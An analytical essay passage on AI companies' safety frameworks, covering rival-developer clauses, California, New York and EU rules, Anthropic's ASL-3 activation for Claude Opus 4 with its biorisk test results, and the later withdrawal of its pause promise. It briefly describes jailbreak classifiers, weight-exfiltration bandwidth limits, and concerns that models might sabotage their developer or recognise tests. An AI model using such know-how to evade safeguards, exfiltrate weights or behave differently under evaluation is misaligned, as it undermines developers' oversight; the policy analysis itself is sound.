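The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If a terrorist can get instructions from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by blocking them in its own. OpenAI also has to announce the change, which METR's 2023 clause did not require. However, it only has to say that it is adjusting its safeguards, and does not have to make the admission of immediate danger that METR wanted.

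The requirement to stay safer than the rival is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a careless developer releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 41 and still meet the requirement. If every other company had the same clause, they could all do the same, so one careless release could lower the standard for the whole industry. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, because several poorly protected models give attackers more opportunities than one. But each company would assess only its own contribution and might conclude that it was small.

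Anthropic added a similar provision in version 2 of its policy, in October 2024. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This provision is closer to METR's duty of candour than OpenAI's clause is. It is also much broader than Anthropic's 2023 exception for an extreme emergency, because an ordinary commercial rival could now trigger it.

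Google DeepMind and Meta can take rivals into account without a special exception. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, so it could use weak protection at other companies to justify its own. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model offered the same help, Meta could argue that the threshold no longer applied to its own model.

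OpenAI guarded against this kind of drift in one of its thresholds. It compares the help a model gives with biological or chemical weapons to what people could do with the tools available in 2021, so newer models from rivals do not make its own look less dangerous. But OpenAI does consider other companies' models when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient, so competitors can still affect the final decision.

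The rival clauses matter more than most of the technical detail when judging whether to believe these promises. Leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another, so a company near a threshold will often have a rival near it too. That is also when a company would lose the most by pausing. Four of the five companies in the table had given themselves some basis for doing less when competition was fiercest.

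### How long the texts last

Companies have revised these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and November 2026, five of them from 2026. The version in the table was in effect from May 2025 until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026.

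OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework too. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

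The changes OpenAI described would tighten its rules, although a company that rewrites its thresholds as its models reach them invites suspicion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that each model had to pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release.

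Under a conditional pause commitment, training continues by default until someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold. These practices reverse that default, because a developer that needs a safety case for every run must stop training unless someone can show that continuing is acceptable. Ambiguous evidence therefore counts against going ahead, which is closer to what Soares asked for in 2023. But OpenAI described the new practices in blog posts, and its formal framework appears to have remained the April 2025 version.

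### Laws that hold companies to their own texts

In 2024, a company that broke its framework mainly risked its reputation. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that give regulators some power over these frameworks.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework does not have to include a promise to pause, but if it does, the developer must comply with that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

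New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must publish their safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require them to pause training.

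The EU comes closest to requiring a pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Under the passages that METR quotes, companies that sign the code may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding.

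A signatory that found an unacceptable risk would therefore have to stop until it had reduced that risk, but each signatory decides for itself what level is acceptable. The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This limits how vague a company can be, but not how much risk it can accept. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the act.

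Even the maximum fines could be smaller than a company's losses from pausing. For example, a company with annual sales of $10 billion might lose $500 million by pausing, while California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this company could owe $300 million. If an official finding showed that it had broken its commitment, the company might also lose recruits and contracts. Such a finding would help with the problem Schelling raised, that a pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see whether someone has kept it.

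A law that punishes broken promises but doesn't require companies to make any also gives them a reason to promise less. In the worked example, Alder would lose 30 by breaking its promise and 100 by pausing, so it breaks the promise. If a law raised the loss from breaking the promise to 150, Alder would pause, as Birch would. But Alder would then make the promise only if the chance of the trigger was below 1/10 rather than 1/3, the same limit as Birch's.

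#### Separate documents for regulators

Companies can avoid some of that pressure by keeping the promise out of the document that regulators enforce. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement on 28 May 2026. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

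OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, since it covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it omits the duty to halt development. Its description of the highest cybersecurity tier nearly repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, yet OpenAI does not commit to a halt when a model reaches that tier. OpenAI instead commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. It may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable, but does not specify what it will do if the risk is unacceptable.

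A company may have good reasons for this separation. If every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones, and the company would find it harder to experiment with standards that nobody yet knows how to meet. But the separation also means that California can enforce the more modest document, while the promise to halt depends on the company's reputation. Anthropic could withdraw its pause promise in February 2026 by changing a policy that was not its SB 53 framework.

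Despite this separation, the law still applies to voluntary policies in some ways. OpenAI's duties under the EU code do not depend on what it includes in a public summary. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This prohibition could apply to a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it, but it would be much harder to use against a company that openly changed the policy first.

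## May 2025: Anthropic reaches a threshold without pausing

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. It did so because of one capability threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

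Anthropic judged that the safeguards were ready, so it released the model without pausing. Supporters of the policy had hoped for this outcome in 2023, because they wanted the threat of a pause to get safeguards built in time. Critics such as Habryka could also claim to have foreseen it, because they thought Anthropic had set itself conditions it could always meet.

### The tests for help with biological weapons

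Anthropic published its results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests. If a model did badly on one, the company could conclude that the model was below the threshold. The others were harder "rule-in" tests, meant to show that a model had crossed it.

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average. Users of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day as Opus 4, scored 42%. Users of Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet-only group's score.

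Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at a factor of 2.8 and found that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the limit, and all the participants made critical errors. But a factor of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 result of 63%, which had a reported margin of 13 points either way. If the internet-only group had scored 22%, the same Opus 4 result would have given a factor of 2.86. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

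The other tests were just as mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
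| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A usable design that evades several screening methods | None |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on the most worrying tests, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

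In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed these results for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Written tests do not measure skill with laboratory equipment or whether an attacker could get the equipment. They also found the upper limit in the planning trial confusing, because five times the internet-only score would be 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%.

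Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the safeguards, because the danger remained plausible after the tests. They pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find. Anthropic reported ten tests of biological risk for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models.

Anthropic therefore acted against its immediate commercial interest when the evidence was ambiguous. It could have cited a trial result below its own limit as a reason to do nothing. Its decision to act anyway is evidence that it took the threshold seriously, but the decision was easier because the safeguards were ready. Without them, the same decision would have blocked the release until Anthropic found other adequate protection.

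#### What nine more months of evidence showed

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had made a significant effort to find out, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results it had not yet published. He concludes that he was wrong in 2023 to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

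On his account, Anthropic would have been pausing in May 2025 over a danger that nobody could demonstrate. A critic can reply that Anthropic's policy never required proof of danger. The company had accepted the burden of showing that a model was far below the threshold, and after nine months it could not show that either. A cautious policy is most useful during this kind of uncertainty, because proof of danger might not come until there is an attack.

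Karnofsky's evidence is a good reason to doubt that crossing a threshold will bring about regulation by itself. It is a weaker argument against having safeguards, and he doesn't use it as one. It also doesn't settle how long a company should be willing to pause for a risk that its own tests can neither confirm nor rule out.

### The safeguards Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures, one against misuse of the model and one against theft of its weights. The measures against misuse focus on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic's advisers had told it that a model would add to the risk mainly by helping an attacker repeatedly over a long period, so the measures were not meant to withhold every fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

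The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for attacks the classifiers miss, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. Anthropic can generate many variations of a new attack and train a classifier to block them. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

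Limits on outgoing network bandwidth make a model's weights harder to steal because such large files take a long time to copy through a slow connection. As a hypothetical example, suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need almost 12 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the security team far more time to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to tighten them "over time" to the point where undetected theft would be very difficult.

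The company also introduced more than 100 other security controls. For example, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to gain temporary access to the weights. Anthropic had estimated that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees, and by its own count 5.2% worked in security or related roles.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether all this met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need an outside reviewer's approval. Anthropic had used outside auditors to improve the design of its controls, and acknowledged that it still had to reduce exceptions to those controls. Outsiders could therefore see that the company had done a great deal of work, but they could not tell whether it was enough.

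### Did the threat of a pause get the safeguards built?

The timing fits the theory that it did. In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards. The plan had four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who could use which version of a model, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. All four were in place for Opus 4. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

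But a careful company might have followed the same schedule without any promise to pause. Karnofsky, who advised on how to carry out the policy, provides better evidence. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much robustness to jailbreaks, for the uses it targeted, without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

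He attributes even more of the effect to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

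Karnofsky was presenting a new policy of this kind, so he had an interest in showing that such policies work. But he specifies what had to happen and why it might not have happened otherwise, and he writes that he is "pretty uncertain" whether this level of protection was worth all the energy it received.

The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good, but it also led the company to concentrate on protecting weights and limiting bandwidth. He considers the bandwidth limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A promise that names particular safeguards can thus draw effort away from others that matter as much.

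A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the threat of a pause in training motivated the company. Karnofsky describes a clear public goal that people inside the company wanted to meet, but he does not report that they feared a halt to training. Anthropic's policy also blocked the release of a model without adequate safeguards, and the prospect of delayed revenue from a finished product may have been enough to get every department's attention.

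OpenAI's experience supports this. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out web tasks by itself, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI described both decisions in its system cards as precautionary, since it had no definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold. It released both models with additional safeguards and did not pause.

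OpenAI built these safeguards even though its framework did not require it to stop training at the High level. Making release conditional on safeguards may therefore create much of the pressure that supporters attributed to the threat of a training pause. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had already published its methods and OpenAI may have wanted to match them. Neither designation is evidence of whether OpenAI would keep its promise to halt development at the Critical level.

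### The change to the security standard eight days earlier

Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Changing a standard can help a company meet a deadline by reducing the work required. The table compares the new version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which had been in effect for six weeks.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
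|---|---|---|
| General aim | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights | Unchanged |
| Outsiders the standard must withstand | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Unchanged |
| Outsiders it need not withstand | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Unchanged |
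| Employees it must withstand | Internal employees, with controls against "most insider risk" | Internal employees, but only those without access to systems that process the weights |
| Employees it need not withstand | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and anyone who has access to those systems or can request it |
| Further protection against insiders | Part of preparing for ASL-4 | Part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

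The only substantive change was in a footnote about employees. Version 2.2 calls the newly excluded group "sophisticated" insiders, but defines them by their access rather than their skill. For example, a researcher who works with the weights might become angry with the company and decide to post them online without help from any government. The standard had to protect against her under the natural reading of version 2.1, but not under version 2.2, although she would be among the people best placed to steal the weights.

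A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements" about a week earlier. Someone replied that this was a more significant retreat than the one the article described. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its page of past versions.

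Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The weapons threat that worried it involved many people using a model without safeguards, and it considered a universal jailbreak more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that these employees did not significantly affect the risk. The ASL-3 security standard also applied to models that could automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, but Anthropic's main concern with those models was that they might sabotage the company from within, which did not generally depend on theft.

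The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, since anyone who finds one can share it immediately. The argument about the number of employees is weaker, because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but one thief could still publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic itself wrote in the activation report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" central to the threat it was guarding against. Still, the new requirement for a second person's approval made insider theft harder, whether or not the standard demanded it.

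#### Would Anthropic have failed the older standard?

Karnofsky reports that people were confused about what the security standard was meant to achieve. Some believed even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic turned out to have. Others believed the company was not trying to stop theft by such employees. He thinks Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without the bandwidth limits.

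If version 2.1 required the higher bar, Anthropic's safeguards were late, and the policy's clauses on temporary measures and on pausing training would have applied. The footnote may therefore have determined whether a pause was due. But version 2.1 required controls only against "most" insider risk. This is the kind of vagueness Schelling warned about, and it would have allowed Anthropic to argue that it already complied.

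The timing of the change fits an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one. Staff preparing to certify the safeguards would have read the standard closely, and might have discovered either that colleagues understood it differently or that the company fell short of it. Anthropic followed its formal procedure, published the new wording before relying on it and explained the change. That is better than ignoring the standard, but a company that found a requirement too hard to meet could do the same.

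Obsolete's main complaint concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 and tests for its warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had also run some tests for that level on Opus 4 and concluded that the model was well below it. But the policy contained neither the promised tests nor the safeguards that ASL-4 would require. The dropped commitment was the one outsiders could check most easily, and Anthropic removed it shortly before it would have applied.

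### What being ready can reveal about sincerity

A company that meets its safeguards deadline does not have to choose between pausing and breaking its word. In the invented example of Alder and Birch, either company would lose 100 by pausing, while Alder would lose 30 by breaking its promise and Birch would lose 150. If the safeguards cost 20, both companies build them, because 20 is less than either would otherwise lose, and an observer still cannot tell which company would pause. If the safeguards cost 50, Birch builds them and Alder breaks its promise, so an observer can tell the two apart.

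Anthropic did not publish the resources its safeguards required, beyond the share of staff in security and a "moderate" increase in computing. Its conduct does count against the most cynical reading, that it never intended to follow the policy. A company with no such intention would probably have announced that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and few outsiders could have proved otherwise. But a company can sincerely intend to build safeguards without intending to pause if it cannot build them.

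Preparations for a pause would have been better evidence of that intention. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training, to run exercises, and to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses were possible. However, the policy no longer included Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Exercises would help staff stop training in an orderly way, but would do little to reduce the revenue the company would lose by stopping.

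## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect.

Anthropic did not lower the protections it had introduced with Opus 4. It promised to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. The change concerned three thresholds that, in its judgement, no model had yet crossed:

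- **AI R&D-4:** a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.
- **AI R&D-5:** a model could dramatically speed up progress in AI itself.
- **CBRN-4:** a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had never clearly defined the safeguards for the last two. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that people generally understood them to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps stopping such attackers from jailbreaking the models.

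| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| A model at AI R&D-4 | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Required safeguards are late | Temporary measures that give equal assurance, or a pause | No general duty to stop |

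Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who compared the versions for GovAI, point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the weaker requirement now stays in force instead of the stronger one.

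### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic kept some narrower promises in an appendix on competitors. The rule now in force is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have to delay development and release in two situations:

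- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

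If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay.

The table shows how the old and new rules would treat a highly capable model without adequate safeguards.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear and significant lead | Must pause | Must delay while the lead lasts |
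| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Must pause | Must delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its requirements, if it acknowledges the risk and presses for regulation | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in | Must pause | Uses its judgement |

The last row could matter often, since Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a promise applies. Karnofsky explains that a company knows little about its competitors' safeguards, or about models they are still training or using only internally. He did not want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence that competitors were being careful, because this could lead to a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and considers both its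 benefits and drawbacks "pretty low".

Even when Anthropic is ahead, the size of its lead limits how long it would have to delay. If it were eight months ahead and regarded a lead of less than three months as insignificant, it would have to wait at most five months, even if adequate safeguards were two years away. Anthropic has not said how large a lead counts as significant.

A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon is no longer enough by itself to require a delay, although METR used that example in 2023 to explain the idea of a conditional pause. Anthropic promises ASL-3 safeguards for such a model, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to provide them.

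#### The revisions between April and July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic said had already been true under version 3.0. By version 3.4, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix did not cover. Every company is free to pause, so the sentence creates no obligation, though it would make it harder for Anthropic to defend refusing even to discuss a pause.

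Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the definition of automated AI research. Those changes matter more here because the remaining promises to delay depend on that definition.

Under the current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

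In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the second test compares progress with its earlier pace, not with what progress would have been without AI tools. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut annual growth from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since threefold annual growth takes two years to reach ninefold, but the model would not pass this test. Anthropic argues that the test should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not evidence of that. The change still narrows the circumstances in which the company would have to delay.

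### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It believes those recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if every developer followed them. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap covers security, alignment, protection against misuse, and policy. Anthropic describes its goals as public ones on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, which required little more than starting projects and writing a document. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

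A more demanding goal was for Anthropic's own staff and systems to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. Although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, it had at least set a test it could have failed.

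Karnofsky expects such goals to work because people try harder when a target is within reach. He writes that a runner in a five-kilometre race will be faster trying for a personal record than for a world record. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than knowing the company might have to stop training. Anthropic staff debated whether the roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, and he calls this "very much an open question".

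Karnofsky's main example of a successful goal is the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks. Habryka disputed this in a reply to the post, saying he believed that anyone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, and that this would be a small obstacle for someone serious about building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

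#### Risk reports and outside review

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its released models and of any internal models that are significantly more dangerous. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that the danger from misaligned models is low. It also lists ways that argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

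Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

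The requirement for the Trust's approval gives it a stronger check than it had over the old pause promise, which the board could remove after only consulting the Trust. However, the board can remove the approval requirement in the same way.

An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but reviewers cannot block a release. Karnofsky thinks compulsory review should ideally begin somewhat earlier, and says lack of time partly explains why it doesn't. He expected voluntary reviews to start sooner.

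Williams and Freund welcomed the reports, particularly their coverage of internal models, but warned that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". Some outside scrutiny has followed. In October 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for withdrawing the promise. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

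In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on the assumption that Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier makes the world safer. If its work mainly causes competitors to move faster, a lone pause might reduce the danger. Any developer can make the same assumption about itself, as Campos warned in 2023. Anthropic's assumption may be correct, but outsiders need evidence of the company's effect on its competitors to assess it.

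Karnofsky gives a somewhat different explanation. He writes that Anthropic changed the policy mainly to correct flaws in its design, not because of a high level of current risk or a recent loss of hope in regulation. He also says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a competitor's pause. In a footnote, he says he believes both accounts are honest, and that such differences arise because people understood the policy's purpose differently from the start.

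If politics was the main obstacle, Anthropic might restore its promise once governments become more willing to act. But Karnofsky writes that unilateral commitments were never a good idea, which gives little reason to expect Anthropic to restore it.

Unlike many of the policy's supporters, he also wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". He argues that a rule that burdens a company heavily for a modest benefit encourages staff to follow its letter instead of its spirit, takes safety researchers away from more useful work, and turns people against safety measures in general. Someone who gives no weight to a company's commercial goals could accept these predictions and still conclude that the company should stop.

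### What the leaders expected

Karnofsky provides the most direct evidence on whether Anthropic expected to face a pause. He reports that its leadership saw "a reasonable probability" of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would likely cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. He saw no plausible way to achieve the matching security in that time except to pause development, "potentially for years", or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar, such as by releasing models only in very limited settings.

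He does not say which leaders he means or how probable they thought it was. A 15% chance and a 60% chance could both be reasonable probabilities, but they would give a company very different reasons to act. Even a 15% chance, though, would make a pause of several years a serious business risk.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was approaching at least one threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. AI R&D-4 was not the threshold that could have led to a pause of years, because crossing it would not have required security against states, but it was the step before AI R&D-5.

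The claim that the security was unattainable is harder to check. Anthropic and Karnofsky both cite a study by the research organisation RAND. The study ranks security from level 1 to level 5 and describes level 5 as "currently not possible". But GovAI equates Anthropic's next standard, the old ASL-4 security standard, with level 4, so the study's description of level 5 does not show that Anthropic could not have met it.

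Still, critics of the company shared this view. Habryka wrote that the ASL-4 security commitments were unachievable from almost any perspective, and that Anthropic would have to either change them or destroy itself. He says he had long told people to assume that the company would change the standard before having to meet it. Christiano and Greenblatt had expected a similar difficulty.

#### What the policy's designers expected in 2023

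Karnofsky helped METR develop these policies before he joined Anthropic. He writes that even then he thought security against states was unachievable if transformative AI came very soon. He supported including it anyway because he wanted people to agree it was desirable, start working towards it and eventually "figure something out" if regulation had not arrived.

Anthropic similarly says it recognised from the beginning that it would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to provide alone. It says it had hoped that by then the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help.

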